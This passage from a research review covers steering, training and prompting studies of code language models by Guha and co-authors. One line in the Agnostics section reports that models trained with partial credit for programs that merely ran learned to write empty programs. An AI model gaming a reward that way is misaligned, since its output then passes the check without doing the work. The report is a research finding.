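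It is weaker evidence that they do so by analysing how the program uses a variable. The vector might only cancel the disturbance that strange names cause, letting the model return to its earlier shortcuts and rely on names that the edits left unchanged. The way the tasks were made adds to this doubt, because the editing stopped at the first mistake. Many of the failed prompts may therefore have been only just past the point where the model went wrong, and a modest push could have been enough to restore the correct prediction.

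With 100 tasks, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. Each model was also tested on its own set of cases, chosen because it got them wrong, so the scores can't be used to rank the models or to estimate how often they make mistakes on ordinary code.

In his talk, Guha said the transfer between languages strongly suggests a shared representation of types, and speculated that it extends to other languages. That is plausible, but the Python and TypeScript experiments used the same kinds of edits, so a vector that counteracts odd names would transfer too. The transfer was less complete in the preprint, where a Python vector corrected 34% of the TypeScript errors from all edits, while a TypeScript vector corrected 51%. Computing a vector from the same edits on an unrelated prediction task would help separate these explanations.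 If that vector also corrected types, the effect would have little to do with types in particular.

An audience member asked Guha whether he had tried reversing the vector. He said they had not, though they had tried random noise of the same magnitude. If the vector activates a type-prediction mechanism, subtracting it on prompts that the model gets right should cause more type errors than subtracting noise. This test would be useful and easy to run, but not decisive, because large changes to activations can break a model for many reasons.

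Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show what more direct evidence could look like. They trained models to keep track of a changing state, altered the internal representation of that state, and checked whether the models applied the next operation to the altered version. On two versions of the task, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. They then studied ordinary steering on English-to-Spanish translation and on changing verbs to the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between activations, and vectors of natural size had little effect. Steering produced the right answers without recreating the model's usual activations at the steered layer.

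This criticism applies only partly to the type study. Lucchetti and Guha did not scale up their vectors, so each one is no larger than the average difference within a pair. But the residual stream carries every addition forward, so adding vectors at five consecutive layers could produce a total change several times the natural difference. In the preprint, steering a single layer worked about as well as steering several for renamed types, but not for deleted annotations, so the criticism applies least to the renamed-type result.

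A steering vector that works also may not be the one the model uses. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that adding a direction to a steering vector doesn't change the output if later layers are unaffected by that direction. Their proof relies on a linear approximation, but it implies that many different vectors can have the same effect, so finding one that works does not identify the model's mechanism.

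Steering could also turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Lucchetti and Guha's test sets contain only failures, so they cannot measure how often this would happen. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering often pushed individual examples the wrong way even when its average effect was positive.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than the main prompting baseline without causing more side effects, such as less fluent text or worse performance on other tasks. Methods that need no training, such as averaging differences, generally did worse than learned ones. These findings do not contradict Lucchetti and Guha's result against prompting,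 because steering open-ended text is quite different from steering the prediction of one type. But they are a good reason not to treat steering as a ready-made fix for code models.

### Steering the choice of language or library

A simpler use of steering is to change which programming language a model writes. For his talk, Guha gave Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B about 150 problems twice, once with a request for Python and once with a request for OCaml. He averaged the activations at the last five tokens of the prompts in each set, subtracted the Python average from the OCaml average, and added the difference at every layer. The model then wrote OCaml instead of its default, Python, when the prompt named no language. Guha showed only a few examples, so the demonstration doesn't measure how reliably the method works.

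Rahman, Guha and Menon tested the idea more systematically on three open-weight models in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026). They used five pairs: Python and C++, the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn, the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy, and the C++ libraries STL and Boost. For each pair, they computed a difference of averages, chose the layer where it worked best on half the prompts, and tested it on the other half.

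Steering greatly increased use of the target language or library when the prompt named neither option, and it often worked even when the prompt asked for the other option. Under neutral prompts, CodeGemma-7B was the easiest to steer and Llama 3.1 8B the hardest. Steering was weaker for rarer targets such as Boost and CuPy, even though people are more likely to need steering toward options a model rarely chooses. In the Matplotlib–Seaborn test, increasing the steering strength also made the output repetitive or incomplete.

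Rahman and colleagues used another model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each output matched the target, and ChatGPT wrote most of the prompts. They did not measure whether the code worked, so broken programs in the right language could still count toward a high score. But their evidence fits their claim better than the type study's evidence fits its claim. They mainly claim that simple directions in a model's activations influence its preferences, and a change in the language the model writes shows this fairly directly.

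### Why Guha studies models through code

The type study shows why Guha considers code a good setting for research on model internals. Lucchetti and Guha could produce several thousand difficult examples for each model without checking them by hand, because their edits left each program's behaviour unchanged except in rare cases where code inspects its own source. Tests and type checkers can then grade the answers without another model as a judge.

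A type checker can confirm that an annotation is allowed, but not that it is the most useful one, and tests cover only the cases someone wrote. Neither method shows how the model produced its output.

But type checkers could help with that too, because they work out the types of many intermediate expressions as well as the final result. Researchers could change a model's internal representation of one variable's type, then see whether its later predictions change as the language's rules require. That would apply Shih and colleagues' test to types and check more directly whether code models reason about them.

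## Failures that come from training data and from prompts

In the type study, an edited program still contained most of what a model needed, and adding a vector to the model's activations often restored the right answer. Many failures have simpler causes. A model may have seen too little OCaml to write it well, or a user may have left out a requirement that the model could not have guessed. More training might fix the first problem and a better prompt the second, but a failed test looks the same in both cases. Guha has worked on both problems with several groups of co-authors.

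### MultiPL-T: training data by translation

The Stack, the dataset behind StarCoder, has 64 gigabytes of Python but about one gigabyte of OCaml. Collecting more is difficult because the dataset already includes GitHub's permissively licensed code. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) first tried simple alternatives. Training the smallest StarCoderBase for longer on existing code barely helped with OCaml and Racket, and made it worse at Lua. Having a model generate its own training examples works for Python, but when the team asked the 15-billion-parameter StarCoderBase for five Racket functions, four had bugs.

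Their solution, MultiPL-T, starts with Python functions from The Stack:

1. The team filters 22.3 million functions down to 432,361. Among other conditions, each must have a description, pass a type checker and use only Python's standard library.
2. A StarCoder model writes tests for each function. The team runs them and keeps the 133,168 functions whose passing tests cover at least 90% of the lines.
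3. StarCoderBase translates each function into the target language 50 times, or 100 times for OCaml.
4. MultiPL-E's small compilers translate the tests, and the team keeps only the programs that pass them.
5. The team removes near-duplicates and fine-tunes a model on the rest.

This produced about 38,000 to 48,000 programs for each of five languages. The table shows pass@1 on MultiPL-E, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

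| Model | OCaml | Racket | R | Julia | Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B | 1.5 → 9.7 | 4.7 → 11.3 | 5.4 → 8.9 | 11.3 → 15.6 | 12.1 → 17.3 |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 6.9 → 19.9 | 11.8 → 21.0 | 10.2 → 17.3 | 21.1 → 35.2 | 26.6 → 31.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 18.3 → 27.4 | 15.9 → 29.1 | 18.2 → 25.5 | 31.8 → 43.5 | 38.1 → 43.9 |
| Code Llama 70B | 23.2 → 29.3 | 21.9 → 33.1 | 23.0 → 28.5 | 41.9 → 44.5 | 41.7 → 44.9 |

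Cassano and colleagues tested each model at several stages of training and reported its best score. This inflates the results slightly, but it can't explain why the 15-billion-parameter model's OCaml score nearly tripled.

StarCoderBase wrote the translations that improved it, and they also improved Code Llama models up to nearly five times its size. So StarCoderBase could already write correct OCaml, at least with a Python version to translate and a hundred tries, but not reliably. Tests identified the correct translations, and fine-tuning on them made StarCoderBase write correct OCaml more often.

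Fine-tuning had some side effects. On 14 new problems that required things like user-defined types and helper functions, the larger StarCoderBase's OCaml score fell from 50.6% to 42.9% after fine-tuning, perhaps because its new training examples were all standalone functions. That drop amounts to only about one problem, and the Racket version's score rose from 28.4% to 41.3% on the same set. Two experienced Racket teachers, who graded the smaller model's programs without knowing which version had written them, gave the fine-tuned version slightly lower marks for style (85.2%) than the original (89.5%).

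### Agnostics: one set of tests for every language

MultiPL-T needs a test compiler for each language, and Python's data types don't always have a natural equivalent. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by testing only what a program prints. A Python exercise might require a function `is_not_prime(n)`. A language model rewrites the exercise to require a program that reads an integer and prints "True" or "False". The same inputs and expected outputs then work for any language. To add a language, a researcher writes a few lines on how to install and run it, plus a short prompt. This took about an hour each for OCaml and Fortran.

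The team used such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts. For each problem, the model writes 32 programs. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of program $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 32 rewards. Training makes programs with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one program out of 32 passes, its $\hat{A}_i$ is about 5.5 and that of each failure is about −0.18. If none passes, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. When the team gave partial credit to programs that ran without errors, models learned to write empty ones.

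The main training set had 5,369 competitive-programming problems. The team tested the results on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, a new benchmark of 499 problems that are much harder than MultiPL-E's. These are the pass@1 scores in percent:

| Language | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 → 23 | 11 → 25 |
| Julia | 10 → 22 | 9 → 25 |
| R | 10 → 15 | 9 → 19 |
| OCaml | 1 → 7 | 0 → 7 |
| Fortran | 0 → 15 | 0 → 17 |

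Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model overall, scored 6% in both OCaml and Fortran, and 12% in Fortran with extended reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model gained less on the easier MultiPL-E, where it improved by 3 to 7 points. Training did not improve two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues suggest that the problems were too hard for them. That would fit the formula, because a model that almost never succeeds has very little to learn from.

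They also wrote that Ag-LiveCodeBench-X was still challenging for the best models in February 2026. Newer models may well have changed that.

### Did training add knowledge?

For his 2025 talk, Guha ran a smaller experiment of this kind and added a check. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder solved about 10% of a language-neutral version of HumanEval in OCaml. After reinforcement learning, it solved 17%, or roughly ten more of the 150 or so problems.

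He then tried to improve the original model without training it. He steered it with the average difference between its activations on OCaml problems it had solved and ones it had failed. Separately, he wrote a better prompt that told the model which libraries he had installed. He explained that OCaml has roughly two dialects, and that one relies on Jane Street's public libraries, which his test machine did not have.

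Steering did not match the trained model, but these extra baselines narrowed the gap. Guha said that because steering clearly had not given the model new knowledge, researchers should ask whether training does so or only aligns the model, which seems to mean getting it to use what it already knows. He still concluded that the training had been worthwhile. The prompt is a slightly different case because it can tell a model what is installed on a particular machine, which OCaml training cannot. Some of the original failures probably happened because the prompt left out information the model needed.

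The Fortran result is harder to explain this way. Before training, Qwen 3 4B produced only 158 working programs in about 172,000 attempts at the training problems, apparently with 10 to 20 sentences of Fortran advice in its prompt. A better prompt alone could hardly account for a rise to 15%, especially as the team left the advice out of the final test. The change in OCaml mistakes also looks like the result of learning the language. In a sample of OCaml programs that Sonnet 4 checked for bugs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%.

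The only information about Fortran or OCaml in a pass-or-fail reward is which of the model's own attempts worked, so the model must have built on fragments from its original training. For languages with at least some public code, a model's knowledge is probably too unreliable to be useful, rather than missing.

These gains matter mostly for small models that people can run themselves. GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, already solved 72% of Guha's OCaml problems.

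### StudentEval: prompts from beginners

Guha's work on prompts began with a study of students who had never used a code LLM. For *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) recruited 120 students who had taken exactly one programming course, 40 each from Northeastern, Oberlin College and Wellesley College. Each student worked on eight of 48 problems at the level of that course.

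A web page showed each student a function's name, its inputs and a few examples of correct results. The student described the function in English, Codex wrote it in Python, and the page showed which examples the code got right. The researchers gave no written description of the task, because students might have copied it. Students could revise their prompts as often as they liked but could not edit the code. On average they eventually solved 57% of their problems, and only 24% of their attempts succeeded.

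These are the 120 students Guha mentions in his talk. StudentEval, the benchmark made from such prompts, contains 1,749 prompts by 80 students. Recruitment for the larger study ran until July 2023, and StudentEval came out in June, so the 80 are probably the students who had taken part by then.

Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had five models generate 200 programs per prompt for *StudentEval* and found that random sampling can mislead students about how good their prompts are. One student's clear description of a function that capitalises every other letter had worked on the first attempt. Given the same prompt, StarCoderBase wrote at least seven functions that behaved differently. A student may think a prompt is reliable because one program worked, or rewrite a good prompt because one program failed.

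Nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for students succeeded less than a fifth of the time with the smaller models, compared with under 3% with the larger ones. Guha estimated in his talk that about a quarter of the failed prompts were good and the students had been unlucky. The 2023 paper supports a much lower number, though it uses a strict standard. Only one failed case with GPT-3.5 and two with StarCoderBase passed more than 80% of the time. The students had used Codex, so some of this apparent luck may come from differences between models.

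### *Substance Beats Style*: vocabulary or information?

When the researchers asked students why prompting was hard, many blamed their vocabulary. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the StudentEval data to test whether the problem was vocabulary or that the prompts lacked information the model needed.

To test the effect of vocabulary, they marked every reference to 12 programming concepts in 953 prompts, then swapped in other terms that students had used, one concept at a time. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". They tried 65 substitutions on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, generating 200 programs per prompt.

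Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one did not reliably improve results. Some changes from a standard term to a nonstandard one made results worse, such as calling a list a "set" or asking a function to "print" its result when it should return it. In Python, a set is a different data type from a list, and printing a value is different from returning it, so these changes gave the model wrong information.

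To study information, experienced teachers broke each problem down into "clues", the facts about a function that successful prompts tended to include. They then labelled how each edit changed the clues in 290 sequences of attempts. A problem about a grocery bill, `total_bill`, has eight:

- The first input is a list.
- The prompt explains how the list is structured.
- The second input is the sales tax.
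- Multiply each item's price by its quantity.
- Add up the results.
- Apply the sales tax.
- Round to two decimal places.
- Return the total.

Rounding is easy to miss. In the first example on the page, the groceries and tax come to 15.4401, but the expected answer is 15.44, so a program that doesn't round fails even if everything else is right.

Thirteen students tried this problem. Student 23's first prompt left out both the rounding and the multiplication. After it failed, the student changed "tax" to "taxes", then changed it back and added a detail about the list that the prompt had already covered, which led to the original failure again. The student then added the multiplication, saw another failure and gave up without ever asking for rounding. Most of the others who reached that point solved the problem on their next attempt by asking for rounding. According to Guha, beginners haven't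 studied how computers store decimal numbers, so a long string of digits doesn't suggest to them that they should round.

Across all the problems, students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time when they had every clue and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. (Lucchetti and colleagues' 2024 preprint gave 86% and 40%, from a slightly larger set of attempts.) The researchers also ran the final prompts on newer models:

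| Model | All clues present | At least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, as students saw it | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

Students whose edits led back to an earlier failure eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. About two-thirds of the edits in these cycles only reworded or adjusted clues that were already in the prompt. Some prompts failed even though they contained every clue. One said to add an entry "if the key is a planet", and the model checked whether the key was in the input dictionary, which was named `planets`.

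The evidence about clues is weaker than the evidence about vocabulary. The researchers compared existing prompts instead of adding the missing clues, and prompts that lacked a clue may have been worse in other ways too. The teachers also chose the clues partly by reading successful prompts, so some link with success was likely from the start. The grocery problem gives stronger evidence, because student after student succeeded right after adding the same fact.

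Codex's prompts didn't include the examples that the students saw. Someone using a chatbot today could paste them in, and the model might infer the rounding from them. GPT-4o also did better than the other models in the table when clues were missing. It dates from 2024, so current models may fill in more, but they still can't infer a requirement that is neither conventional nor in the prompt.

### How much detail does a model need?

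In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) directly varied the amount of information in prompts to find out whether models do badly at parallel programming because they lack the knowledge or because the benchmark's prompts are too short. Their method, PartialOrderEval, begins with a very detailed prompt for each problem, then shortens it in stages by summarising it or removing paragraphs or sentences.

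Of 60 problems that use OpenMP, a system for splitting work across processor cores, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 29 with no description, 40 with the original prompts, 48 with 200-word summaries and 58 with the most detailed prompts. Its HumanEval score hardly changed between the original and the most detailed prompts, so extra detail helps most on specialised tasks.

The experiment shows that a low score on a short prompt can greatly understate what a model can do with help. It doesn't show that the model already knew parallel programming, because a prompt that explains the algorithm supplies knowledge the model may have lacked. GPT-4.1 wrote the most detailed prompts by describing a correct solution step by step, and Zi and colleagues edited or regenerated them where necessary until this same Qwen model scored at least 80%, so a high score was guaranteed.

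CanItEdit, an earlier benchmark that Guha co-authored, applies a similar idea to code editing. Each edit has both a detailed and a terse instruction, so the difference in scores reflects how much a model depends on the detail.

The same issue affects training data for code editing. Researchers have usually collected this data from commits, the saved changes in a project's history, but programmers tend to describe commits tersely and mix unrelated edits together. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1.8 million edits that people made with Claude Code, OpenAI Codex or Cursor Agent up to early October 2025. These coding agents usually explain a change and its purpose much more fully. Models fine-tuned on AgentPack did better than those trained on earlier collections of human commits. Clearer descriptions may be only part of the reason, because the agents' code also differs from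 human code.

### Guha on learning to program with LLMs

Guha has often led Northeastern's introductory programming course. In his 2025 talk, he said that LLMs make him significantly more productive but that their benefit to a typical developer was still unclear. He cited controlled studies in which LLMs slowed developers down.

He is more worried about students. "The goal when you're in college is not to be productive," he told an audience member who asked about the future of computer science education. A teacher who assigns Pac-Man does not need 50 copies of the game. Guha isn't sure the student learns anything when a model does the work. He makes an exception for courses about using the models, one of which he teaches. He thinks there is probably a good way to use LLMs in other courses too, but that teachers don't yet know what it is.

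This is a teacher's judgement, since the StudentEval research measured how well students prompted, not what they learned. However, an experiment by Majeed Kazemitabaar and co-authors, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, suggested that such tools may help people learn. It involved 69 learners aged 10 to 17, about half of whom could use Codex. But those learners had expert-written task descriptions and feedback from instructors, which a student working alone with a chatbot may not have.

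Students also need to understand the code they get back. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Guha co-authored, tested 32 beginners and found that they struggled to understand LLM-written code. Students who let a model do their early exercises may miss the practice they need to check its work later.
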